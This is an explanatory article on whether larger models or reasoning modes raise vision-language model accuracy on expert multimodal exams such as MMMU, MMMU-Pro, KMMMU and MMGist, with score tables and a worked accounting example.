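# Model size, reasoning mode and accuracy on expert-level multimodal exams

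## What the exams test, and what size and reasoning mode mean

Expert-level multimodal exams are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They pair college- or professional-level problems with images, such as a balance sheet, a circuit diagram, a medical scan or a line of sheet music. Researchers use them to test vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text.

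Developers have two main ways to raise a model's score. They can train a larger model, one with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), or they can train the model to reason at length, writing out intermediate steps before its answer. A larger model needs more memory, and usually more arithmetic per token (the word fragments in which these models read and write), whether the question is easy or hard. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) lists the largest model in Google's Gemma 4 family at 64 GB and the smallest at 4.6 GB. Long reasoning lengthens the output without adding parameters. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, users pay for reasoning tokens but never see them in raw form. A reply in the company's forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning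 tokens and a 300-token answer come to about 3,300 billed tokens, eleven times what the user reads. Anyone choosing between the two approaches wants to know which produces more correct answers, and whether some errors persist with both.

### The parts of a model, and which part grows

Qwen3-VL, a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the usual structure of a multimodal model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes three modules. An image encoder, first trained separately on pictures and their captions, cuts the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A connector, here a small two-layer network, merges each two-by-two block of patches into one "visual token" in the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual tokens alongside the question and writes the answer.

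The language model learns about the picture only through that channel. If the encoder blurs a digit, the language model can only infer it from context. Qwen3-VL passes along somewhat more information by also feeding in features from three depths of the encoder, and Gemma 4 lets the user choose a limit between 70 and 1,120 visual tokens per image.

When developers scale a family up, the language model does most of the growing.

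| Model | Image encoder | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 300M | 2B | 2B |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 300M | 4B | 4B |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 400M | 8B | 8B |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 400M | 30B | 3B |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 400M | 32B | 32B |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 400M | 235B | 22B |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 150M | 5B | 2.3B "effective" |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 150M | 8B | 4.5B "effective" |
| Gemma 4 12B | none | 12B | 12B |
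| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 550M | 26B | 3.8B |
| Gemma 4 31B | 550M | 31B | 31B |

The largest Qwen3-VL has nearly 120 times as many total parameters as the smallest, but its image encoder is only a third larger. Gemma 4's encoder grows less than fourfold, while the core of its language model grows roughly sixteenfold. So when a larger model outscores a smaller one from the same family on an exam, the language model is the likely reason, because their image encoders are similar.

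Gemma 4 12B is an exception because it has no encoder, only a single matrix of 35 million parameters that projects raw image patches into the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without an encoder, trained from scratch on the same data with the same total computation. The encoder-free models did worse at answering questions about images. Adding 0.4 billion parameters to the language model, as many as the encoder would have had, improved its text scores but came nowhere near closing the visual gap, which was widest on reading text and charts. These were small models (1.7B and 4B in the main comparisons) and the tests were mostly easier than expert exams, so the result does not apply directly to a 12B model on college questions. It does mean that parameters reserved for vision and parameters added to the language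 model have different effects, and a label such as "8B" doesn't show how many of each a model has.

Model size means the number of parameters, with 8B standing for eight billion. The two right-hand columns of the table differ for models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds many alternative sub-networks and only a few of them run for any given token. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. The total governs how much memory the model needs and, on the usual view, how much it can know. The active count governs the arithmetic per token. (Gemma's two smallest models complicate this further with large lookup tables, which Google leaves out of the "effective" count.)

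Models can rank differently by total parameters than by active parameters. The 235B model has seven times as many total parameters as Qwen3-VL-32B but about a third fewer active ones. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Qwen3-VL-32B are a useful pair to compare because their total counts nearly match while their active counts differ tenfold.

For closed models, nobody outside the company can fill in such a table. OpenAI's *gpt 5.6* guide describes three tiers by purpose: Sol for flagship capability, Terra for a balance of intelligence and cost, and Luna for cheap high-volume work. "Larger" then means a higher product tier, and tiers may differ in training as well as in size.

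### Four exams

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for the field. Some fifty university students collected questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, and the team kept about 11,500 after removing duplicates and the easiest tenth. The questions test perception, subject knowledge and reasoning, and about 94% are multiple choice. Ninety college seniors answered 900 of the questions, each in their own subject, with textbooks but without the internet, and scored between 76.2% and 88.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the main test set, where random guessing gets about 24%.

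One of the baselines, GPT-4 given only the text, scored 33.8%, ten percentage points better than guessing, which suggested that some questions could be answered without the image. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such questions in *MMMU-Pro*. They gave MMMU's questions, without the images, to four text-only language models, with ten tries at each question, and dropped every question that at least three of the four usually got right. One MMMU question asks for labels for the five stages of a bacteriophage infection in a figure. Llama-3-70B responded that it could not see the image but still picked the right option, since only one option put the stages in their biological order.

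Yue and colleagues sampled 60 of the remaining questions per subject and increased the answer choices from four to ten. GPT-4o proposed the extra wrong answers, Claude 3.5 screened them and people checked the result. Reviewers also cut 70 questions that had little to do with their images, which left 1,730. Annotators then made a second version of each question as a screenshot or photograph, so that the model receives a single image with no separate text. A model's MMMU-Pro score is its average over the two formats. Both changes lowered GPT-4o's score, from 64.7% with the original options to 54.0% with ten, and to 49.7% when the question was inside the image. Its average of about 52% was the best at the time, and the strongest models now score near 90%. Yue and colleagues estimated the human range for MMMU-Pro, 73.0% to 85.4%, from the old MMMU answers; no experts took the new test.

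KMMMU (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) is a Korean exam built entirely from Korean papers: civil-service recruitment tests, 252 technical certification exams, public-sector competency tests and academic olympiads. Lee and colleagues began with 68,214 questions and ran four vision-language models on them in turn, deleting the questions each model answered correctly. This removed 18,309 questions with Phi-3.5-Vision, 8,390 with InternVL-3.5-38B and 38,049 with two Gemini 2.5 Flash models combined, leaving 3,466, or about one in twenty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a random sample of Korean exams. Low scores on it are partly a product of the filtering, and comparisons between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

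KMMMU has two subsets. KMMMU-Local consists of 300 questions that depend on Korean law, standards, institutions or official terminology. KMMMU-Adv consists of 627 questions that three further models all answered wrongly. One of the three was the version of Qwen3-VL-235B trained to reason at length. That version scores 7.66% on KMMMU-Adv, while its counterpart without the long reasoning scores 15.05%. This gap isn't evidence that reasoning hurts accuracy, because it results from selecting only questions that the reasoning version had already failed. On the full KMMMU, the reasoning version scores higher.

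*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) selects its questions from 18 popular benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro. It was built partly to save compute, because a single run of one 27B model over all 18 took 775 hours of GPU time, much of it on items that did not distinguish between models. Three rounds of filtering reduced the benchmarks' 23,250 items to 7,262. The first removed 9,465 items that five models, each trying eight times, usually answered correctly without the image. The second removed 4,954 items on which twelve models of very different strength averaged over 90% with the image. Such items show saturation, meaning that nearly every model succeeds and the score no longer distinguishes them. The third removed 1,569 items that human reviewers confirmed had wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or answers that the scoring script could not match. The remaining items from MMMU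 and MMMU-Pro form a category called Expert Knowledge. Other categories cover skills such as counting objects and reading documents, so MMGist's overall average is not an exam score, though the Expert Knowledge and Medical columns come close to one.

Only 15.7% of MMMU's items remained after this process. The five models tested without images averaged 51.2% on MMMU, compared with about 34% for GPT-4 in 2023. Some of the rise in MMMU scores since then therefore probably came from improvements in language models' knowledge and guessing that had nothing to do with the images.

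### One question, worked through

One accounting question from MMMU requires sight, knowledge and reasoning. The image is an adjusted trial balance, a table listing a company's accounts with each balance in a debit or credit column. The question asks what retained earnings (accumulated profit kept in the business) the company should report, and the choices are $17,800, $16,800, $15,550 and $12,280.

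The model first has to find the retained earnings row, $4,200, in the image without confusing it with salaries payable, $6,000, two rows higher. It also has to read revenue, dividends and three expense figures from the right rows.

The solver has to know several things that the table doesn't state. The $4,200 is the balance before the current year's profit is added. Profit is revenue minus expenses, and dividends are subtracted afterwards. Salaries expense is one of the year's expenses, but salaries payable is a debt and is left out of the calculation.

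The reasoning is then short:

74,000 − (5,600 + 24,000 + 22,800) = 21,600

4,200 + 21,600 − 8,000 = 17,800

GPT-4V wrote out nearly all of this correctly, but it took $6,000 as the retained earnings figure, reached $19,600 and reported that no option matched. Yue and colleagues class this as a perception error, a wrong answer that begins with misreading the image. In a knowledge error, the model lacks a fact, term or convention. For example, GPT-4V picked out the double circles in a diagram of an abstract computing machine but lacked the convention that they mark an "accept" state. In a reasoning error, the model gets the image and the facts right but makes a mistake in the steps that follow. Asked what happens to a mouse if a head gene replaces a tail gene, GPT-4V worked out that head structures would form at the tail end, but then chose the option with no head and two tails. Annotators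 have sorted 150 of GPT-4V's errors along these lines. Perception and knowledge errors can be hard to separate, since Yue and colleagues count a misreading as a knowledge error if it results from lacking a convention.

The model could have caught its mistake by adding up the trial balance. Both columns must total $126,100, but with $6,000 in the retained earnings row the credits add up to $127,900. The model's answer was also missing from the options, which was a second sign of an error. Longer reasoning could in principle have corrected this answer. It would have had less to check on another MMMU item, a supply-and-demand graph for credit card borrowing, where GPT-4V put the crossing point at 9% instead of 8%, because the graph has no column total.

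### What counts as reasoning mode

In reasoning mode, or "thinking", a model trained to do so writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. Its non-reasoning counterpart is the version of the same model that answers without that trained chain. Reasoning mode differs from a chain-of-thought prompt, which is an instruction to think step by step that anyone can give to any model. On the standard format of MMMU-Pro, the prompt alone raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 42.7% to 55.0% but lowered VILA-1.5-40B's. Yue and colleagues report each model's score with whichever prompt gave the higher result.

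Lee and colleagues gave every model on KMMMU the same prompt, which encourages it to show its working. Their non-reasoning models therefore reason a little too, so the measured gain from reasoning mode is relative to short working. It would probably be larger relative to answers with no working.

Developers deliver reasoning mode in three forms. One is separate checkpoints, or separately saved sets of parameters, which Qwen3-VL uses. Its thinking and non-thinking models share the same size, design and early training, and then the Qwen Team fine-tunes one on ordinary answers and the other on long worked solutions. For the worked solutions, the team discards mathematics problems that a text-only attempt could solve. It also uses text alone to transfer reasoning skill from stronger models, which trains the language model but leaves the encoder unchanged. Comparing the two checkpoints holds size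 constant, but the gap between them mixes the effect of writing more steps with the effect of different training.

Gemma 4 uses the same checkpoint with thinking on or off, and a marker in the system prompt turns it on. Comparing the two modes would therefore isolate the effect of thinking, but published results seldom include that comparison. The Gemma Team report their vision results with thinking on and set them beside the older Gemma 3 27B with thinking off, which confounds mode with model generation. Newer Qwen models have also moved to a single checkpoint with a thinking switch. Together AI, which hosts open models, lists Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus as hybrids with thinking on by default, so a score labeled only "Qwen3.5" may well be a reasoning score.

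The third form is a setting for how much to reason. On GPT-5, reasoning effort can be minimal, low, medium or high, with medium as the default according to a developer's blog post, *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)* (2026). GPT-5.6 has six levels, from none to max, and OpenAI has kept the setting for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 2.5 models took a token budget, which capped the length of the reasoning. One model can be tested at several settings, but the effort labels are not quantities, and "medium" on one model need not match "medium" on another. Evaluators also tend to test only one setting. Yuan and colleagues set closed models to medium, and Lee and colleagues used the vendors' defaults, so both sets of GPT-5 results are probably for medium effort. Yuan and colleagues also cap every response at 16,384 tokens, so a model that reasons at great length could reach the limit before it answers.

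### Three views

Researchers disagree about how much model size and reasoning mode help on expert exams. Some hold that size matters most, because a larger model knows more and does nearly everything somewhat better. On KMMMU, Lee and colleagues found that scale raised scores consistently, while reasoning mode brought smaller and less even gains. Others put explicit reasoning first, because expert questions take several steps and a model that writes them out can catch its own mistakes. The Qwen Team reports markedly better results on complex tasks from its thinking variants. A third view is that many of the remaining errors start from a misread image or a missing fact, which longer reasoning does not fix. Lee and colleagues' findings also support this view, since they trace many KMMMU failures to unfamiliar conventions and local knowledge. The three views are hard to tell apart from average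 scores, but they imply different results in cases like the misread trial balance. If the first is right, a larger model in the same family would read the row correctly. If the second is right, the same model would notice the mismatch by reasoning for longer. If the third is right, neither change would help much until the model got better at reading the table.

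## The view that model size matters most

Lee and colleagues state this view most plainly, concluding from their Korean exam, KMMMU, that model scale "consistently improves performance" while reasoning at answer time "yields smaller and less consistent gains".

Within the Qwen3-VL family, larger models score higher, with especially big gains in subjects such as mathematics and social science. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that training a larger model gives it more capacity and broader knowledge, both of which help on the exam. They infer from the weaker results of reasoning mode that longer deliberation is not enough when an error starts from a missing fact or a misread image. The scores support the claim about size better than the claim about reasoning.

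### Scores on KMMMU

Lee and colleagues tested 26 models three times each and report the averages. They gave the 17 open models the whole exam but, to save money, gave the nine closed models only its hardest subset, KMMMU-Adv. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each final answer against the key. On a sample of 600 answers, it agreed with human graders between 88% and 98% of the time, depending on which model wrote the answers.

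The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-VL on the full exam. The three subject columns are for the versions without reasoning.

| Qwen3-VL | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points | Math & Stats | Social Sciences | Business & Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 14.24 | not tested | | 8.52 | 15.75 | 22.88 |
| 4B | 19.88 | not tested | | 13.22 | 21.78 | 34.43 |
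| 8B | 24.56 | not tested | | 22.61 | 29.53 | 37.95 |
| 30B-A3B | 29.45 | 35.47 | 6.02 | 30.54 | 39.37 | 46.09 |
| 32B | 35.65 | 37.80 | 2.15 | 43.91 | 48.95 | 52.15 |
| 235B-A22B | 39.44 | 42.05 | 2.61 | 53.01 | 53.81 | 57.87 |

The overall score rises with every increase in model size, by 25.2 points in total, or about 3.7 points per doubling of total parameters. The standard deviation across the three runs was below one point for every model in the table, so sampling noise does not explain even the smallest increase. The Natural Sciences score rises steeply, from 9.61% to 41.40%, while the Arts & Design score hardly changes. The overall score counts each question once (the paper's caption describes an average over disciplines, but the arithmetic does not match that), so Engineering, with 1,229 questions, has the most weight. The Engineering score rises by 17.6 points.

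Comparing the 25 points gained from size with the two to six gained from reasoning is unfair, because the sizes span a nearly 120-fold range while reasoning mode is a single switch. At 32B, turning on reasoning adds 2.15 points, more than half of the 3.79 points gained by moving to the largest model, 235B, which takes about seven times the memory. At 30B-A3B, reasoning lifts the score to 35.47%, practically the same as the 32B model reaches without reasoning, although the 32B model runs ten times as many parameters per token. Lee and colleagues tested no reasoning versions below 30B, so their KMMMU results don't show what reasoning does for small models.

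They have better evidence that the reasoning gains are uneven. In Math & Stats, reasoning adds 16.4 points at 30B-A3B but only 3.1 at 235B. In Engineering it lowers the 32B model's score by half a point, and in Law & Ethics it lowers the 235B model's score by 3.5 points. *Sage-Med* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, found a similar pattern. In all four pairs of Qwen3-VL models that it compares, the reasoning version does better on medical reasoning and worse on general image understanding. But the reasoning versions also do better on knowledge-intensive questions, which counts somewhat against the idea that deliberation can't help when the problem is a lack of knowledge.

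### Why a larger model should know more

The link Lee and colleagues draw between size and knowledge is their interpretation of the scores, since they did not measure knowledge directly. The best support for it comes from work on text.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) observes that some facts, such as the year somebody founded a university, cannot be worked out. A model may guess that the year falls between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right one from those roughly 500 possibilities takes about nine bits of information, however the model is designed. Li cites earlier measurements showing that language models can store roughly two to four bits per parameter, so the number of parameters limits how many such facts a model can hold.

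Training data mention a few facts constantly and most facts rarely, and a larger model retains more of the rare ones. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and describes the accuracy of a model with N parameters on tier i by an S-shaped curve:

T_i(N) = L_i / (1 + e^(−k_i (log N − m_i)))

Here L_i is the highest accuracy that models reach on the tier, k_i is the steepness of the curve, and m_i is the size at which a model gets halfway to L_i. More obscure tiers have a larger m_i, so their curves start to rise at a larger model size. The average of the seven staggered curves is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size.

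Li tested this on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. In a linear fit, size accounts for about 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² of 0.91). Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict accuracy better (R² of 0.67) than active parameters do (0.41). Newer models did not recall measurably more facts than older models of the same size. Larger models therefore appear to keep their advantage in stored facts, while their advantage in skills such as reasoning and following instructions tends to shrink within a year or two because developers have become much better at building those skills into small models.

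*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that how well language models recall scholarly references depends on both model size and how often the topic appears in training data. Below a certain combination of the two, models invent references, and above a higher one, they gain little from further growth. Larger models improve mostly on less-cited work. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that going from 1B to 27B parameters cut the share of facts that a model had not stored from 85% to 23%. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, and their remaining errors came mostly from failing to retrieve stored facts. At that level, adding parameters can help little, at least for the kind of facts tested.

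The KMMMU results match this account only in part. If larger models did better mainly because they had memorized more, they should gain most in subjects full of facts. The largest gain is instead in Math & Stats, at 44.5 points, while Law & Ethics, which requires knowledge of statutes, gains 12.5. Korean statutes may be so rare in training data that even the 235B model is near the bottom of the curve, which would fit *Predictable Confabulations* reasonably well, but this wouldn't explain the large gain in Math & Stats.

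Mixture-of-experts models offer a further test, because their total and active parameters can vary separately. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two open models from Meta, both use 17 billion parameters per token, but Scout has 16 sub-networks to select from in each layer and Maverick has 128. Maverick scores 38.95% on KMMMU and Scout scores 33.67%, so more stored parameters seem to help even when the arithmetic per token stays the same. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Qwen3-VL-32B have nearly the same total parameters, but the 32B model uses more of them per token. It leads by 6.2 points overall and by 13.4 points in Math & Stats.

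So larger models probably have two advantages, more stored knowledge and more computation per token. Reasoning mode may substitute for the extra computation, since it lets the model compute more by writing more tokens. This appears to be what happens in Math & Stats, where reasoning adds 16.4 points at 30B-A3B, more than closing the gap to the 32B model without reasoning. Neither pair is a clean experiment, because the models in each pair also went through separate training runs.

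### Other model families

Results on MMGist allow the same comparison across several model families. Yuan and colleagues asked each model every question eight times and instructed it to reason step by step.

| Model | Average of seven categories | Expert Knowledge (MMMU and MMMU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 25.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 45.6 | 38.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.3 | 45.0 |
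| InternVL3.5-4B | 32.5 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.8 | 26.3 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.8 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 42.0 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.8 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47.3 | 41.7 |

Average scores rise with size in all three families, by 24.2 points for Gemma 4, 7.3 for InternVL3.5 and 5.3 for Qwen3.5. The Qwen3.5 figure is misleading for exams. From 9B to 27B, Qwen3.5 gains nine points on Expert Knowledge but only half a point in its average score, because its score on reading diagrams and documents drops from 65.5% to 55.4%.

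In the Gemma 4 family, the 26B-A4B model uses slightly fewer parameters per token than E4B but scores 13.3 points higher on Expert Knowledge. The knowledge account predicts this lead, since the 26B model has more than three times as many total parameters. But its image encoder is also nearly four times as large, so some of the lead could come from better image perception.

Comparisons between model families give weaker support to the view that size matters most. Qwen3.5-4B beats InternVL3.5-38B on the seven-category average, 42.0% to 39.8%, with about a tenth of the parameters. The larger model leads by three points on Expert Knowledge, as one would expect if factual knowledge, unlike other capabilities, can't be compressed into fewer parameters, but it trails by 4.6 points on Medical. Qwen3.5-4B may also have run with thinking mode on, which would give it an advantage unrelated to size.

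Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026), in *EuraGovExam*, found much the same with about 8,000 civil-service exam questions from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union, each shown to models as a single scanned image. Larger models score higher within families. Qwen2-VL scores 25.5% at 2B, 31.4% at 7B and 44.7% at 72B, and Ovis2 scores 28.3% at 8B and 35.5% at 32B. Across all the open models, though, the logarithm of size explains only 41% of the variation in scores. LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older model, scores 19.0%, below Qwen2-VL-2B. Kim and colleagues suggest that document processing, training methods and the design of the image encoder account for much of the rest. In *SciVideoBench* (2025), which tests models on questions about scientific videos, InternVL-3's score rises with size from 14.0% to 35.7%, but in some other cases a larger model did no better or slightly worse.

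Model size predicts accuracy better on Li's questions (R² = 0.91) than on civil-service exams (R² = 0.41). Li designed the questions to test only stored facts. Exam questions also require the model to read a page and work something out, and size predicts those abilities less well when the comparison includes models from different developers.

### Closed models and their tiers

The evidence is thinner for closed models because their developers do not disclose parameter counts, so outsiders can compare only product tiers. The MMMU Pro leaderboard from Vals AI (2026), a company that runs public benchmarks, covers four generations of OpenAI models. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one attempt per question and a standard deviation of about one point.

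| Generation | Smallest tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | nano, 55.05 | mini, 70.54 | 72.39 |
| GPT-5 | nano, 70.94 | mini, 78.91 | 81.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | nano, 73.58 | mini, 79.25 | 87.51 |
| GPT-5.6 | Luna, 85.03 | Terra, 86.47 | Sol, 88.84 |

Higher tiers score higher in every row. In the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 generations, most of the gain comes from moving up from the cheapest tier, and the step from mini to the full model adds less than three points. Vals AI lists the top GPT-5.4 tier at extra-high reasoning effort, so that row, an apparent exception, mixes size with reasoning. By GPT-5.6 the tiers are less than four points apart, partly because scores near 90% leave little room for improvement. The gaps are larger on KMMMU-Adv, which is much harder. GPT-5 scores 30.57% there against 21.32% for GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 52.42% against 45.14% for Gemini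 3 Flash.

Comparing models across generations gives a different impression. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model of its generation, beats the full GPT-5 by 3.5 points at less than a sixth of the price per token. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Luna is larger than its price suggests or a year of better training improved accuracy more than several tiers of size. A smaller model can even outscore a larger one within the same generation. On the civil-service exams in Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.7%.

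MMGist's comparison of open and closed models gives some indirect support to the view that size matters most. Large open models nearly match closed ones at reading diagrams and documents (58.8% against 62.5%), but trail by 16.5 points on Expert Knowledge. If the closed models are much larger, Li's work would predict a gap concentrated in knowledge. Yuan and colleagues describe it as a gap in combining what the model sees with expertise, and make no claim about size.

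### Objections to the KMMMU evidence

The word "consistently" is too strong for KMMMU itself. Google's Gemma 3 scores 20.49% at 4B, 21.59% at 12B and 23.78% at 27B. That is a gain of 3.3 points for nearly seven times the parameters, while Qwen3-VL gains 15.8 points between 4B and 32B. Lee and colleagues base their conclusion on Qwen3-VL and don't discuss the difference.

A floor effect may explain part of this. About 82% of the questions are single-choice with four options, so blind guessing would earn about 20% on the whole exam. All three Gemma 3 models score close to that, so any gains from size may have been too small to show. Gemma 4 improves a lot with size on MMGist, which suggests that Gemma models are not insensitive to size in general. Still, a 27B model scoring near chance is a problem for the view that size matters most. VARCO-VISION-2.0-1.7B, which was trained for Korean, scores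 23.59%, about the same as a Gemma 3 model sixteen times its size. Lee and colleagues point out that the best Korean-focused model, at 14B, reaches only 27.55%, and conclude that language specialization is not sufficient. That conclusion is fair, but the model they compare it with, which scores 42.05%, has 17 times as many parameters and runs in reasoning mode.

Models of different sizes in the same family also differ in how developers trained them. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes extra training for the lightweight models, which first learn from answers written by stronger teacher models, then write their own answers while training moves their word-by-word probabilities toward the teacher's. This raises the smaller models' scores, so comparisons within Qwen3-VL probably understate the effect of size alone. The 2B and 4B models also have a smaller image encoder, which has the opposite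 effect. There is no good way to work out the net effect from published scores, and for closed models, outsiders don't even know what the differences are.

Some of the low scores reflect incomplete answers. Human annotators checked 100 outputs from each of six models and found no complete final answer in 51% of those from Qwen3-VL-2B, against 18% for the 30B-A3B model without reasoning. The exam counts a missing answer as wrong, which would help explain why the 2B model scores below guessing. Among the reasoning versions, 31% of the sampled outputs from the 32B model and 22% from the 30B model had no complete answer. These rates are too high for the exam as a whole, because Lee and colleagues balanced the sample across question formats, which over-represents open-ended questions. They still suggest that incomplete answers explain part of the gain from size among the smallest models and part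 of the reasoning model's shortfall at 32B. A longer output limit or better training in when to stop might reduce the number of incomplete answers.

The most serious objection is that the exam may understate what reasoning can do because of how its questions were filtered. The last of the four filter models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, removed 19,681 of the 23,147 questions that reached it. If that model was using its reasoning mode, the exam contains only questions that a reasoning model had already failed.

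The KMMMU paper doesn't report which mode the filter ran in. According to Google's *Gemini thinking* guide, 2.5 Flash thinks by default, deciding for itself how long, unless the user sets its thinking budget to zero. The smaller 2.5 Flash-Lite, which filtered just before it, does not think by default. OpenRouter resells access to many models, and its *Gemini 2.5 Flash API* page states that thinking stays off there unless the user asks for it. Lee and colleagues used Google's own interface with default settings for their later tests of Gemini 3. If they did the same when filtering, 2.5 Flash was reasoning. The size of its cut also suggests this, though a stronger model could have made such a cut without thinking.

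KMMMU-Adv gives an idea of how much this kind of filter can matter, because two of the three models that Lee and colleagues used to select its questions were reasoning models. The gain from reasoning disappears on that subset: Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scores 11.70% without reasoning and 11.80% with it, and the 32B model scores 12.92% and 12.55%. The gain from size between 2B and 235B also shrinks, from 25.2 points on the full exam to 5.3. The distortion should be worse than any Gemini caused on the full exam, since the 235B reasoning model that helped select the questions probably shares mistakes with the smaller models in its family.

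The earlier filters would favor reasoning models on the questions that remain. Flash-Lite, and probably the two open models before it, answered without long reasoning, so deleting the questions they got right removes the ones that need no deliberation. The last filter most likely outweighs this, since it removed 85% of the questions left at that point, but the published data aren't enough to calculate the net effect. If Gemini 2.5 Flash used its thinking mode, the two to six points that reasoning adds on KMMMU are better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of what it adds on Korean exams generally. Comparing the same Qwen3-VL models on MMMU-Pro avoids this particular problem, because the models used to filter its questions were not given the images.

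## The view that explicit reasoning matters most

The KMMMU comparisons of reasoning mode used separately trained checkpoints. The best evidence for the view that explicit reasoning matters most comes from cleaner tests, which give one model the same exam at different effort settings so that only the amount of reasoning changes. In the most striking of these, on OpenAI's GPT-5, raising the effort added more points than moving up to the next larger model.

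### GPT-5 at minimal and high effort

OpenAI sells GPT-5 to developers in three sizes: the full model, mini and nano. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the minimal reasoning setting returns answers quickly, "without extensive reasoning first". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists MMMU-Pro scores for all three sizes to compare them with its own models. The last column gives the scores OpenAI published for high reasoning effort.

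| Model | Minimal effort | High effort | Gain in points | High effort, from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 53.7 | 67.3 | 13.6 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 36.5 | 57.2 | 20.7 | 62.6 |

Raising GPT-5 nano's reasoning effort from minimal to high adds 20.7 points, while moving from nano to mini at minimal effort adds 17.2. For mini, the same increase in effort adds 13.6 points, while moving to the full model at minimal effort adds 9.0. So nano at high effort beats mini at minimal effort, and mini at high effort beats the full GPT-5 at minimal effort. Nano's output also costs a fifth as much per token as mini's, although the extra reasoning tokens offset part of that saving.

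The Qwen Team took both scores for the full GPT-5 from OpenAI's report and measured mini and nano itself. OpenAI's high-effort scores for mini and nano are 6.8 and 5.4 points higher than the Qwen Team's. Differences in prompting or question format could explain this. OpenAI averages the standard and screenshot formats, according to a footnote in its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). OpenAI's figures strengthen the case for reasoning, because nano at high effort (62.6%) nearly matches the full GPT-5 with little or no reasoning (62.7%), at a twenty-fifth of the price per token.

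The 62.7% may not be GPT-5's score at minimal effort, though. The Qwen Team labels it that way, but LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists the same number as GPT-5 without thinking. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-5 at minimal effort is a different model from the non-reasoning one in ChatGPT. If the score belongs to the ChatGPT model, the top row of the table compares two models instead of one model at two settings. This problem doesn't affect the rows for mini and nano, or the Qwen Team's own runs of the full GPT-5 on mathematics problems with diagrams, where the gaps are even wider. In those runs, high effort raises the score from 45.8% to 70.9% on MathVision and from 43.0% to 84.1% on MathVerse.

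OpenAI's older models offer a rough check. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, scored 60.3% on MMMU-Pro, about two points below GPT-5 with little or no reasoning. Nearly all of the 18-point improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 appeared when GPT-5 reasoned at length. The small reasoning model o4-mini, released a few months before GPT-5, scored 73.4%, 13 points above GPT-4.1.

Minimal effort may be an unfairly weak baseline, however. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests what decisions about images and video a model can make without deliberating, includes a condition that puts the model in thinking mode but leaves its thought empty. Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate in that condition than with thinking switched off. A model that has learned to rely on reasoning may do worse when a setting cuts its reasoning short than a model trained to answer directly, which would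 inflate the apparent gain from reasoning. This may be one reason few other models have a gap as wide as GPT-5's.

### Which skills gain from more effort

An average over a whole exam doesn't show which questions improve. Yuan and colleagues broke the gain down by skill on MMGist, a benchmark they filtered from 18 others. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The table gives the average score of the five models.

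| Skill | Low | Medium | High | Gain, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM reasoning | 38.9 | 46.0 | 49.1 | 10.2 |
| Expert knowledge (MMMU and MMMU-Pro) | 53.9 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 6.2 |
| Visual logic | 27.2 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 4.0 |
| Spatial understanding | 64.6 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 2.0 |
| Diagrams and text in images | 64.3 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 1.9 |
| Visual perception | 59.2 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 1.5 |
| Medical | 42.5 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
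| Average of the seven | 50.1 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 3.8 |

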